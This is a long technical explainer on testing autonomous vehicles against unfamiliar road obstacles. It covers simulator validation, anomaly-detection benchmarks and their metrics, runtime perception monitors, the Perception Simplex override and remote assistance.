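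| Camera network, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simulator missed real failures in the first and third tests and predicted failures that did not occur in the second. Combining the tests would hide much of this because the totals are close, with failures in 7 of 16 real runs and 5 of 16 simulated runs.

The researchers then gave the lidar system's planner the true positions of the obstacles. The planner passed all eight runs both in reality and in simulation, so the earlier real-world failures had come from perception, which worked better in the simulator than in reality.

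Tests with a model car at walking pace cannot establish how often simulators give robotaxi developers misleading results. There does not seem to be a much larger published comparison of pass and fail results for a full-size car. In their 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues still call for datasets of paired simulated and real drives that report every combination of pass and fail results.

### Replaying and rebuilding recorded drives

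Log replay feeds recorded sensor data to a new version of the driving software. If the recording contains a wet-floor sign, the sign's colour, shape and laser reflections are real, but the recording does not respond to what the new software does. If the old version moved left when it was 40 metres from the sign and the new one would carry straight on, the replay still follows the old path and never shows the sign from close up and straight ahead. Testers can use the replay to measure how far away the new version detects the sign, but not to find out whether the car would have stopped. Even measuring that distance requires the fleet to have passed such a sign and somebody to have found it in the data, which is harder if the old software missed it.

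Developers can also stage the event they want to record. Waymo's most common method is to act out a scene on a closed course, record it, and then change the positions or speeds of other road users in simulation (Waymo, 2022). This creates near-collisions without putting anyone in danger.

Scene reconstruction turns a recording into a three-dimensional model, so the simulated car can leave the recorded path. One method, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as many soft-edged coloured blobs. A program adjusts the blobs until pictures rendered from the original camera positions match the recorded images, then renders the scene from new positions. Waabi, a driverless-truck developer, rebuilds scenes from lidar and camera data and reuses the objects in new scenarios.

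According to Waymo (2026), the images produced by purely reconstructive methods break down when the simulated route strays too far from the recorded one. Waymo is promoting an alternative, but the claim is plausible because a camera that passed to the left of a folding sign has no picture of its right side. A distant sign may also return too few lidar points to determine its shape. Software that has learned what cars look like can fill in the hidden half of a car, but it has learned less about objects it has rarely or never seen.

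### Learned world models

A learned world model generates sensor data frame by frame in response to the car's actions. The Waymo World Model builds on Genie 3, a general video-generating model from Google DeepMind. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers control it with written prompts, driving inputs or a layout of the road and its users. Waymo's example scenes include an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur, a tumbleweed the size of a car and a flooded street with floating furniture.

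Unlike a replay, such a model can produce an object that no Waymo car has encountered, so engineers may have no recording to compare it with. Video of an elephant shows what elephants look like, but not how Waymo's lidar responds to one. The same problem arises when the model converts ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation. Waymo describes this as its most realistic option, but a dashcam does not measure distance, so the model has to infer the lidar data. A generated wet-floor sign could look right on camera and still return more laser light than a real one would.

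Waymo calls the simulations "hyper-realistic", but The Decoder notes that the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations. Philip Koopman, a researcher on automated-vehicle safety, raised the same problem in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026): "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Waymo pointed to its safety record, which is evidence about how its cars drive in general but cannot show whether a simulated obstacle, such as an elephant, resembles a real one.

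In March 2025, Waabi announced a "realism score" of 99.7 per cent for its simulator. The method recreates real drives in the simulator and measures how far the vehicle's simulated path differs from its real one (Tech Brew, 2025). Waabi prefers this to comparing overall statistics, such as how often the vehicle brakes hard. The model-car results support that choice, since simulated and real tests can produce similar totals even when their individual results are opposite.

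Waabi's 99.7 per cent score measures how accurately its simulator predicts positions, not how often verdicts agree. In Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, Waabi's chief executive, Raquel Urtasun, explains that after a truck has driven 30 metres, the simulator predicts where everything will be to within 10 centimetres, or 0.3 per cent of that distance. Waabi compares snippets of about 20 seconds, in which a truck travelling at 30 metres a second covers 600 metres. If the error grew in proportion to the distance, it would reach two metres, more than half the width of a lane. Waabi calculated its own score, and a high average over many drives could hide a large error in the few with an unfamiliar object.

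### Validating a simulator

Engineers need to compare sensor data, perception errors and vehicle motion separately to find out where a simulator goes wrong. Suppose a car approaches a wet-floor sign on a wet road at 30 miles an hour and needs 51 metres to stop. The mismatches in the table are invented.

| Comparison | Method | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Record a real sign from measured distances, render the same views and compare the lidar points and pixels | The simulated plastic reflects more laser light |
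| Perception errors | Run the same detector on the real and simulated data | The detector reports the sign at 60 metres in simulation but 40 metres on the track |
| Vehicle motion | Send the same steering and braking commands to the real and simulated cars | The simulated car stops in 45 metres instead of 51 |

A simulation can match reality on one of these and not on another. Even if the simulator renders the sign perfectly and the detector reports it at 48 metres both in simulation and in reality, the simulated car can still stop in time while the real one hits the sign. Two errors can also cancel out, so that the simulator gives the correct result despite being inaccurate.

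A simulation needs to match the timing of real perception errors as well as their average rate. A tracker can usually compensate for a few missed frames scattered through a drive, but the same number in a row can cause a crash, as happened when Apollo lost track of a pedestrian for a second.

A large mismatch between the simulated and real vehicles may also leave the test result unchanged. With the same steering commands, the simulated model car turned in a circle with a radius of about 0.98 metres in either direction, while the real car's radius was 1.79 metres to the left and 1.14 metres to the right. But when the planner had the true obstacle positions, both cars passed every run and followed similar paths, presumably because the controller kept correcting the steering.

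Few researchers check every stage of a simulation. In the 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues sorted measurements into four groups: sensor data and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 of the 235 studies used measurements from at least two groups, and three used all four. Running the test in a second simulator does not replace a comparison with real-world results, because the results from two simulators can agree and still differ from reality.

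How closely a simulator must match real driving depends on what it is used to test. In interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), engineers from several companies said that a simulator good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a simulated benchmark of unfamiliar driving situations, pairs each altered route with a normal one at the same place and with the same traffic. Comparing the two isolates the effect of the alteration within the simulator, but the benchmark's developers do not claim that the results transfer directly to real roads.

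The checks also go out of date when engineers retrain the detector or replace a sensor, because a previously harmless mismatch can become important. The engineers then have to work out which comparisons to repeat.

### Staged objects on a closed course

Closed-course tests provide real-world results to compare with the simulation. On its test track, Waymo (2020) recreates scenes that its cars have already passed in simulation, partly to keep checking the simulator. These runs also test the sensors, computers and brakes together.

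Waymo's main test site is Castle, a former air force base in California. At a demonstration there, Consumer Reports watched staff play a careless moving crew and spill boxes in front of a car, a test for what Waymo calls "foreign objects or debris". IEEE Spectrum also describes cars steering around boxes strewn across the road. Waymo (2020) reports a library of more than 40,000 structured scenarios, including one in which a refuse lorry leaves empty bins scattered about. These accounts show that Waymo tests for debris, but not how often the cars fail. There appears to be no public record of which objects are used, how many times each test is repeated or how often the cars pass, and no comparable result for a ramp closed with cones or barriers.

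Repeating track tests takes a lot of time and staff. Fremont and colleagues needed eight people for half a day to set up their scenario, then another half day for about 25 runs of 10 to 15 minutes each. If a vehicle passed 25 independent runs, testers could be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate was below about 11 per cent. Lowering that bound to 1 per cent would require 300 runs without a failure, which would take 12 half days at the same pace.

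A wet-floor sign needs no motor or trigger, so each run might take only five minutes. But testing ten objects at three speeds, in three kinds of light, and on wet and dry roads requires 180 combinations. At 25 runs each, that is 4,500 runs, or 375 hours of driving, for each major version of the software.

Safety also limits the choice of test objects. A team can let a car hit a plastic sign, but hitting a concrete barrier at motorway speed would wreck the car. A foam copy of the barrier avoids the damage, but it may reflect laser light differently from concrete.

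Waabi avoids the danger of using real hazards by inserting simulated ones into the sensor data of a real truck, a method called mixed reality. The truck's motion and most of its surroundings are real, but because the hazards are simulated, the test cannot show whether the truck's perception system would detect real ones.

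## Testing whether perception notices unfamiliar objects

Staging real objects on a track is slow, so to test more of them, researchers collect photographs and lidar scans of roads and mark every unfamiliar object. An object is unfamiliar if its kind is absent from the training data or very rare in it. A detector can process these images and scans quickly, so developers can repeat the test after each software update.

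When a recording shows a wet-floor sign in the lane, for example, tests can check whether perception detects an object there, whether it identifies the object as a sign, and whether the software determines that the car should go around it. Software can pass one of these checks and fail the next. Most published scores for unfamiliar objects measure only whether the object is detected.

### Collections of unexpected objects

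In *Lost and Found*, Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016) published what they believed was the first public dataset devoted to small hazards and lost cargo. They placed 37 types of object, including a pallet, a tyre and a toy car, in 13 street settings and filmed them with a pair of cameras. They outlined the objects in 2,104 frames from 112 video sequences.

The test half of the dataset contains 35 types of object, but only nine of them are missing from the training half. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey, recommends treating the other 26 as background. A tyre is not an unfamiliar object to a detector trained on pictures of tyres.

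Pinggera and colleagues also tested a detector that needs no object classes. It compares the two camera views to determine whether each small patch of the image is flat like a road or upright like an obstacle. It could find objects 5 centimetres high from 20 metres away. On the test set, its detections covered about 40 per cent of the average obstacle's area, with about three false detections per frame. In one scene, every method they compared missed a low piece of timber.

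*The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) builds on Cityscapes, a collection of labelled photographs of European streets. One test set consists of 1,000 images with objects such as cats, sofas and boats pasted in. A second uses 275 photographs from the Lost and Found dataset, leaving out scenes in which the "hazard" is a child or a bicycle because Cityscapes already includes both. A third was designed to change every three months, with new objects from the web.

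*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) uses only real photographs. It includes 100 images from the web with 26 types of unfamiliar object, such as animals and unusual vehicles, which can appear anywhere in the scene. Another 327 images show 31 types of obstacle on the road itself, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps.

CODA, a 2022 collection of 1,500 street scenes, includes more than 30 kinds of rare objects. Standard detectors trained on large driving datasets had an average recall of at most 12.8 per cent on these objects.

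Lidar datasets came later. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) describes its dataset as the first public one for road anomalies with dense three-dimensional labels. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that the STU dataset contains 72 drives with a 128-beam lidar. Some of the objects were already on the road, and the researchers placed others, such as buckets, chairs and surfboards.

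### Average precision and the false-alarm rate

A detector gives every pixel or lidar point an anomaly score, and engineers choose a threshold above which it counts as part of an unfamiliar object. Average precision summarises the results over all thresholds. A program sorts the pixels from the highest score to the lowest and calculates precision and recall at each position k in the list:

average precision = Σ (recall_k − recall_(k−1)) × precision_k

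If two of ten pixels belong to an obstacle and rank first and fourth, precision is 1 out of 1 at the first obstacle pixel and 2 out of 4 at the second. Each obstacle pixel adds half of the total recall, so the average precision is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, or 75 per cent.

The false-alarm rate at 95 per cent detection, usually written FPR95, uses a single threshold. Engineers lower the threshold until the detector flags 95 per cent of the obstacle pixels, then measure the share of normal pixels it also flags. With only two obstacle pixels, the detector has to flag both. That puts the threshold at the fourth position, where the detector has also flagged two of the eight normal pixels, a rate of 25 per cent.

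A low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false detections when obstacles fill very little of the image. In SegmentMeIfYouCan's obstacle photographs, obstacles fill 0.12 per cent of the image and clear road about 39 per cent. The best detector in the original comparison had an FPR95 of 0.8 per cent. It therefore flagged obstacle pixels covering 0.11 per cent of the image and clear road covering 0.31 per cent, so nearly three-quarters of what it flagged was road.

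A third common measure, AUROC, can hide this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous point scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that a group of networks had an AUROC of 90.9 per cent on the STU validation drives but an average precision of only 6.9 per cent.

Pixel-based measures also favour large objects. Chan and colleagues therefore counted whole obstacles as well, and treated an obstacle as found if its overlap with the detection exceeded 25 per cent of their combined area. The detector with the FPR95 of 0.8 per cent had an average precision of 85.1 per cent, but it missed 136 of the 388 obstacles at a threshold chosen to balance precision and recall. With a lower threshold, it might have missed fewer obstacles but made more false detections.

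### How detectors find objects without a class

The simplest method, maximum softmax, uses the class probabilities that a network already computes for each pixel. The highest probability may be 0.97 (for "road") on a patch of tarmac, but may be only 0.55 on a wet-floor sign. Subtracting each from 1 gives anomaly scores of 0.03 and 0.45, so a threshold of 0.3 would flag only the sign. The method fails when the network is confident about a wrong class. In an example from Blum and colleagues, a network labels a tiger as a person with high confidence.

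Researchers can also measure uncertainty by running several networks and comparing their outputs. Vassilev and colleagues, for example, calculated the mean and standard deviation of the stop-sign probabilities from five detectors. Low sun and fog affected the detectors most. But all five were trained on the same image collection, so their outputs could agree even if they all failed to detect an object absent from it.

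Engineers can also train a network to be uncertain about strange objects. They paste animals or furniture into street photographs and train the network to give every class the same probability on the pasted pixels. With 19 classes, each gets a probability of about 0.05, which makes the anomaly score about 0.95. The method relies on the network reacting the same way to strange objects that were really in the scene. The network may instead learn to recognise traces of the pasting, such as unnatural edges. Blum and colleagues included real photographs partly to expose this problem.

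Reconstruction methods compare the scene with what the software would expect to see. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020) describes a version for roads:

1. The software erases a patch of the road in the image.
2. One network fills the gap using the surrounding road.
3. Another network compares the result with the original image.

If the patch contained a wet-floor sign, the filled-in version would show tarmac, and the comparison would reveal a yellow shape. But a road repair can also look different from the tarmac around it, and a grey object on grey tarmac may look almost the same.

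The table shows how these methods performed on the obstacle photographs in Chan and colleagues' original comparison.

| Method | Average precision | FPR95 | Obstacles missed (of 388) | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 15.7% | 16.6% | 255 | 1,494 |
| Group of networks | 1.1% | 77.2% | 335 | 3,758 |
| Reconstruction of the road | 52.6% | 47.1% | 79 | 580 |
| Training with extra objects | 85.1% | 0.8% | 136 | 151 |

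Training with extra objects gave the best pixel scores. Reconstruction missed far fewer obstacles but produced almost four times as many false detections. Nearly a third of the photographs came from the reconstruction study, which may have helped that method.

Results on the SegmentMeIfYouCan web photographs have improved since 2021, when the best average precision was 85.5 per cent, with an FPR95 of 15.0 per cent. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 92.8 and 2.9 per cent, with a method that does not retrain the underlying network or show it extra objects. On the obstacle photographs, a method trained with extra objects still did better.

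*OoDDINO* (2025) reports an average precision of 93.1 per cent and an FPR95 of 0.06 per cent on the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes. In the same comparison, maximum softmax has an average precision of 40.3 per cent and an FPR95 of 10.4 per cent, but Chan and colleagues measured an average precision of 5.6 per cent for that method on their Fishyscapes validation images. The two studies probably used different underlying networks or images, so comparing scores from separate papers is a poor way to judge progress.

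### Predicting occupied space

Occupancy prediction divides the space around the car into small cubes and estimates whether each one is occupied, whatever fills it. The planner can avoid any occupied cube in its path, so the system doesn't have to recognize a wet-floor sign to avoid it. To create training data, engineers combine lidar scans from several moments in a drive and mark the cubes that contain solid surfaces. A network learns to predict these marks from camera images, sometimes with lidar as well.

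The size of the cubes limits what the system can represent. An area 80 metres square and 6.4 metres high contains 640,000 cubes if each is 40 centimetres wide. A sign 60 centimetres high would occupy only one or two cubes. Halving the cubes' width would show the sign's shape better but produce 5.12 million cubes, eight times as many to compute.

The method doesn't need a class for each object, but the network still learns from examples and can miss a shape unlike any of them. The training data may also contain errors. If the lidar missed a thin chain, the data marks that space as empty, and the network learns to predict empty space there. An average score over all cubes would barely reflect such errors, because buildings, parked cars and the road surface account for most of the occupied space.

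### From false alarms to needless braking

Benchmarks measure false alarms in pixels, which does not show how often a car would brake unnecessarily. In a two-megapixel photograph from the Fishyscapes version of Lost and Found, an FPR95 of 0.06 per cent means that about 1,000 normal pixels are wrongly flagged. The software could ignore them if they were scattered singly across the image, but a single patch of them on the road would look like an obstacle. Engineers therefore also need to measure false alarms per frame or per hour of driving.

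In an invented example, a camera takes 10 frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, and the detector wrongly reports an obstacle in 1 of every 1,000 frames, which produces 36 false alarms an hour. If the car encounters a real unfamiliar obstacle once every 100 hours, there are 3,600 false alarms for each real obstacle, and a car that braked for every alarm would be unusable.

Requiring several detections in a row removes many of these false alarms. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) notes that an anomaly in one frame is likely to appear in the following frames too. But false alarms often persist as well, because a shadow or a repaired patch of tarmac stays in view for longer than a tenth of a second. The table compares false alarms that occur independently in each frame with false alarms that have a 50 per cent chance of continuing into the next frame. Both types still affect one frame in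 1,000 overall.

| Detections required in a row | Needless brakings, independent alarms | Needless brakings, persistent alarms | Extra delay | Distance covered at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 an hour | 18 an hour | none | none |
| 3 | 1 in 28,000 hours | 4.5 an hour | 0.2 s | 2.7 m |
| 10 | almost none | 1 in 28 hours | 0.9 s | 12 m |

Persistent alarms last two frames each on average, so they start less often, but they are much harder to filter out. The car travels 12 metres while waiting for ten detections, almost half of the 26 metres it needs to stop on a dry road. At 65 miles an hour, it would travel 26 metres during the same delay.

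The rule can also delay the response to real obstacles for longer than the table shows. If the detector has a 95 per cent chance of finding a wet-floor sign in each frame, independently of the others, it has an 86 per cent chance of finding it in all of the first three frames and a 60 per cent chance of finding it in all of the first ten. After a missed frame, the count starts again while the car gets closer. Requiring three detections in any five frames would raise the chance of confirming the sign within the first five frames to 99.9 per cent, but would also allow more false alarms. The same trade-off between faster confirmation and fewer false alarms arises when a car uses such a detector as a runtime monitor.

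### Naming an object from a written description

An open-vocabulary detector can look for objects that engineers describe in words. It typically contains one network that turns a region of an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text. Training on captioned pictures makes the two lists similar when the picture and text match. An engineer can then enter "wet-floor sign", and the detector reports the regions whose lists are similar to the one for that phrase.

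This lets developers add a class without collecting and labelling new driving data. But someone still has to think of the phrase or use a general one such as "object on the road", which could also match a manhole cover. The detector may also struggle with a sign lying flat on a wet road at night, because most photographs of such signs are taken indoors.

ROADWork, a dataset of work zones in US cities, covers a more common setting, with cones, barriers, signs and workers. Open-vocabulary detectors performed poorly on these work zones, and detectors did much better after further training on the dataset. This suggests that even familiar objects can be difficult to detect in an unusual arrangement. The dataset also includes the paths that vehicles can take through the work zones.

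### Deciding what a rare scene means for driving

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a Waymo dataset that tests the path a system chooses. It contains 4,021 camera recordings, each 20 seconds long, of rare situations such as road closures, people in uniform directing traffic, animals, debris and flooded roads. The paper gives the total length as about 12 hours, but 4,021 recordings of 20 seconds would last about 22 hours.

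To see how rare such scenes are, the researchers searched 6.4 million miles of driving. Automatic rules selected 0.1 per cent of it, and reviewers kept about 30 per cent of that, leaving 0.03 per cent of the total. The rules used labels from Waymo's detection and tracking software, so they were less likely to select scenes in which that software had missed the object. The researchers also chose some scenes by hand and used Google's Gemini model to search for particular rare objects, which may have found some of these missed scenes.

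For each scene, people rated three possible paths from 0 to 10 for safety, legality, reaction time, unnecessary braking and efficiency. A system's path gets the full rating of a human-rated path if it stays close enough to it. Beyond the allowed distance, the score falls quickly:

score = rating × 0.1^(e − 1)

where e is the error divided by the allowed error. A path with 1.2 times the allowed error from a path rated 10 would score about 6.3. The lowest possible score is 4, which even a car that turns right when every rated path turns left receives.

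Average scores ranged from 7.54 to 7.99 among the six methods that Xu and colleagues describe in detail from the 2025 leaderboard. Because the minimum score is 4, an average near 8 can include some badly wrong decisions. A good path also doesn't prove that the system noticed the hazard, because the right response may be the same as in normal driving.

Vision-language models can describe a scene and state what the car should do, so researchers can compare these statements with the models' driving. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 rare scenes, including road closures and construction zones, and asked ten models to explain their decisions and plan a path. In one example, the explanation was that the right side of the lane was closed, so the car would slow down and steer slightly left, but the planned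 path continued straight at the same speed.

Each explanation stated up to four steering and acceleration actions. Depending on the model, at least one stated action differed from the planned path in 50 to 97 per cent of scenes. The paths matched 50 to 77 per cent of the individual actions. The researchers also scored the paths from 0 for a crash to 10 for driving like an expert. When an explanation and its path disagreed, they turned the stated actions into a second path and compared the two scores.

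| Model | All stated actions matched the path | Average path score | Stated actions scored higher in disagreements, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50% | 3.65 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 4.05 | 61% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33% | 4.18 | 68% |
| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 5.06 | 38% |
| Molmo2-ER | 3% | 2.15 | 80% |

Replacing the original paths with the stated actions improved the average score for eight of the ten models. The exceptions were the two versions of Alpamayo, a model built for driving, which had the best original scores. Hiding the explanation from the part of Alpamayo 2 that plans the path changed its score only from 5.06 to 5.10. An explanation that mentions a closed lane is therefore weak evidence that the car will avoid that lane.

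A reasonable path that ignores the navigation instruction scores 4, so a low score does not necessarily mean dangerous driving. The expert's actions scored only 5.93 after the researchers reduced them to the same simple categories and converted them back into a path. The test also does not simulate how other road users would react.

The figures cover all types of rare scene, not just closures. They also don't measure how often the models interpreted a scene correctly. If a model misinterprets a closure, chooses to continue and plans a matching path, its explanation and path still agree perfectly.

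### Known test objects, distance and thin obstacles

Once researchers publish pictures of unfamiliar objects, developers can train on them, and the objects are no longer unfamiliar. Blum and colleagues therefore released only small validation sets, kept the test images private and asked developers to submit their programs. Chan and colleagues published their test images but not the labels. Developers can still look at those images and adjust their methods after seeing each score. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this risk and warn that their benchmark cannot certify a system for use on real roads.

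The test sets are also small. A detector that found all 388 obstacles in SegmentMeIfYouCan could still miss up to about 0.8 per cent of real obstacles, at 95 per cent confidence. That figure assumes the 388 are a random sample of real obstacles, but researchers chose and placed many of them. Chan and colleagues left 85 images of night scenes and extreme weather out of their main results. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) criticises existing benchmarks for their narrow range of weather, scenes and objects, and proposes a broader one.

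Pixel scores don't measure whether a car could still stop. A wet-floor sign covers 16 times as many pixels at 10 metres as at 40 metres, so a detector that finds the sign only at 10 metres can score well on a set that includes both distances. A car at 30 miles an hour, however, needs 26 metres to stop. Hoss and colleagues cite a framework from the US road-safety regulator that proposes measuring the distance at which a system detects each obstacle. Developers can compare that distance with the stopping distance.

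Pixel scores also do not reflect the consequences of a mistake. Missing 500 pixels of a cardboard box counts the same as missing 500 pixels of a concrete block, and a false detection beside the car's path counts the same as one directly ahead.

Thin objects are especially hard to detect. An object's width in pixels is roughly the camera's focal length in pixels times the object's real width, divided by its distance. The Lost and Found cameras had a focal length of 2,300 pixels, so a chain 2 centimetres thick would be less than two pixels thick at 26 metres and about half a pixel thick at 85 metres. If the chain is dark and hangs in front of dark tarmac, its few pixels may differ little from the road.

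Lidar may not help much in detecting a chain across a driveway. Scan lines 0.2 degrees apart are about 9 centimetres apart at 26 metres, so a chain stretched level could lie between two of them. A sagging chain would cross some lines but return only a few scattered points, which software may discard as noise. One of Waymo's recalls concerned chains and gates, yet a detector that misses every chain could score highly on a benchmark made up mostly of toys, boxes and tyres.

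## Monitors, safe stops and remote help during driving

No collection of test objects is complete, so a car also needs a way to respond to things that nobody tested. A runtime monitor triggers a safer response when one of its checks fails during a drive. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 miles an hour on a wet road when its lidar detects a small solid object ahead and its camera detects nothing. The car can slow down before determining which sensor is right. At 15 miles an hour, it needs about 16 metres to stop on wet asphalt, compared with 51 metres at 30 miles an hour. It can also move sideways within its lane to leave more room. Once it has a closer view, it can pass the object, take another route, stop or request advice from a person.

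### What a monitor can check

The monitor in this example compares two sensors. If they disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

A monitor can also look for physically implausible tracks. If a wet-floor sign seems to jump 5 metres in a tenth of a second, it would have to be moving at 50 metres per second, so the tracker has probably confused two objects. It is also suspicious if an object disappears from the list of tracked objects while nothing blocks the view. Such a check might have helped in the track test where Apollo lost the pedestrian for at least a second before the collision.

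Another check compares the perception system's output with the stored map. If the map shows an open lane but the system detects a row of cones across it, either the map is out of date or the detection is wrong, and both are reasons to slow down. But if the system misses the cones, its output matches the outdated map and the monitor detects no conflict.

The simplest check is for low confidence, using the classifier's own probabilities or an anomaly detector, though a network can be confidently wrong.

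### Comparing camera and lidar

Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, built a monitor that compares sensors. One neural network detects objects in camera images and another in lidar data. Each produces a list with every object's class, width, height and distance. The monitor works in three steps:

1. It calculates a safety zone around the car from its speed, steering angle, size and braking ability.
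2. It discards objects outside the zone.
3. It looks for pairs of objects, one from each list, whose properties differ by less than set thresholds.

If an object detected by one sensor still has no match from the other when a time limit runs out, the monitor reports an inconsistency. The time limit is necessary because the two sensors run at different rates, but it delays the alarm.

The researchers tried the monitor on a stationary model car, one-eighth of full size, in three scenes.

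| Scene | Camera | Lidar | Monitor's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden pedestrian outside the safety zone | Missed | Detected | Consistent |
| Wooden pedestrian inside the zone | Missed | Detected | Inconsistent |
| Traffic light inside the zone | Detected | Detected | Consistent |

All three verdicts were what the researchers expected, but three scenes are too few to estimate an error rate. The car did not react to the verdicts, and the researchers leave adding that response to future work.

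The monitor treats two empty lists as consistent, so if neither network has learned to recognise wet-floor signs, both may miss one and the monitor will report no problem. The two lists were also not fully independent, because both networks used the same detector design and both lists took their distances from the lidar.

### A simple detector that can override the learned one

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a system with two layers. The mission layer is the ordinary driving software. The safety layer detects obstacles from the geometry of the lidar points rather than relying on a second neural network. If it finds an obstacle that the mission layer has missed, and the car could hit that obstacle within the time it needs to stop, the safety layer applies the brakes.

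The geometric method, Depth Clustering, examines each vertical column of lidar points from the bottom up. It calculates the slope from each point to the next:

angle = arctan(rise / distance along the road)

On a flat road, the rise and the angle are both zero. If the next beam hits a wet-floor sign 10 centimetres above the road and 25 centimetres beyond the last road point, the angle is about 22 degrees. The method treats a change of more than 10 degrees as the start of an obstacle. It requires no training examples and does not identify the object.

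The method is simple enough that the researchers could calculate what it will detect, an analysis they first published in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022). It is certain to detect an obstacle that is tall enough for two beams to hit, or one that a single beam hits if the slope is steep enough. The required height generally grows with distance. For the 64-beam lidar in Waymo's public dataset, it stayed below half a metre out to 75 metres, so the method would detect a 60-centimetre wet-floor sign within that range but might miss a thin chain.

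These results assume that every beam that hits something solid returns a measurable signal. That assumption fails for very absorbent or transparent surfaces, and in rain, dust and fog. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth, which would reduce a range of 75 metres to 75 centimetres.

The detection distance also sets a maximum speed:

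v_safe = √((a·L)² + 2·a·D) − a·L

where a is the braking deceleration, L the computing delay and D the distance within which the detector is certain to find the obstacle, minus a small margin. This is the stopping-distance equation solved for speed. In the researchers' simulation, with a coarser lidar, braking at 7.5 m/s² and an obstacle 75 centimetres high, the limit was 17.71 metres per second, or about 40 miles an hour. That corresponds to a detection distance of only about 21 metres. On wet asphalt, with braking at 2.5 m/s², the same distance would allow about 23 miles an hour.

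The researchers tested the geometric detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's dataset, which contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that the car could have hit. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had found all of them. In 153 cases the label was larger than the real object, and in 10 the detector had split one vehicle into two. But the same object can appear in many consecutive frames, so the result is weaker evidence than 7,565 separate obstacles would provide. The labels also cover mainly vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, so the test provides little evidence about how well the detector finds debris or cones.

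They then ran 2,400 simulations of a car approaching a stationary vehicle, with Apollo 5.0 as the mission layer. In a third of the runs, they deleted the vehicle from Apollo's list of objects. At starting speeds below the 17.71 m/s limit, the outcomes matched those of a car that braked immediately, including collisions in runs that began too close for any car to stop. Above the limit, the car crashed more often when the vehicle was deleted than when it braked immediately.

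If the learned system misses a solid barrier closing a ramp, the override would still brake, because the geometric detector finds a tall surface across the car's path. If a row of cones closes the ramp instead, the detector may find every cone and still let the car through, because the car can fit through a wide enough gap without touching any. Bansal and colleagues do not discuss cones, but this follows from their design, which leaves out classification because a car does not need to classify an obstacle to avoid hitting it.

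The override also applies only to missed objects. If the mission layer detects the wet-floor sign but classifies it as harmless litter, the safety layer does not intervene. Bansal and colleagues chose this deliberately. In their example, a deer jumps into the road, and hitting it may be safer than swerving into other traffic, but the safety layer cannot determine which is better.

### Asking a human

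In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives a vehicle advice or permission while the vehicle keeps control of its own driving. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers how they use it. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's staff cannot steer or brake a truck, and that the truck follows a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox describe similar arrangements. Tesla, by contrast, says its staff may drive a car remotely as a last resort. They may take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and may never exceed 10.

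Philip Koopman disputes Waymo's distinction between advising and driving. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he describes the company's assistants as drivers "in a very real sense", though not full remote operators. An assistant who wrongly tells a car that a closed lane is open has helped decide where it goes, even if the software steers.

According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the assistant sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car perceives, and can rewind the video. If the car has missed some cones, the 3D picture presumably omits them, but the video may still show them. The car usually sends the assistant a question, such as which lane an unusual arrangement of cones closes. The assistant can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path.

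All seven companies claim that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, according to Carrier Management (2026). This is plausible when the sensors can detect the danger. Waymo, for example, describes a car that delayed a suggested manoeuvre because a cyclist was about to enter its path. The claim is less convincing for a closed lane, because a car that needs remote help to interpret the cones may be unable to detect that the advice is wrong if the lane is physically clear.

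Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way connection delay of 150 milliseconds to its US remote-help centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. The person helping also has to look at the scene and answer, and Waymo's letter puts the average total at "a matter of seconds". A car at 30 miles an hour covers 67 metres in five seconds, so it has to avoid immediate collisions by itself. Motional's cars are usually stationary or moving very slowly when they send a request for help.

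If remote staff don't answer or the connection fails, the vehicle should enter a minimal risk condition, a stable and usually stopped state. Aurora's trucks pull off the freeway, and Waymo's cars keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over.

These measures do not help if the car fails to detect that it needs help. Waymo's remote assistants respond to requests from its cars and do not watch them continuously. In May 2026, a Waymo carrying a passenger in San Francisco drove through a construction zone. The passenger told CBS News that the car sped up despite the signs and lights (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The account does not establish whether the car requested advice, but if it had identified the road as open, nothing would have triggered a request.

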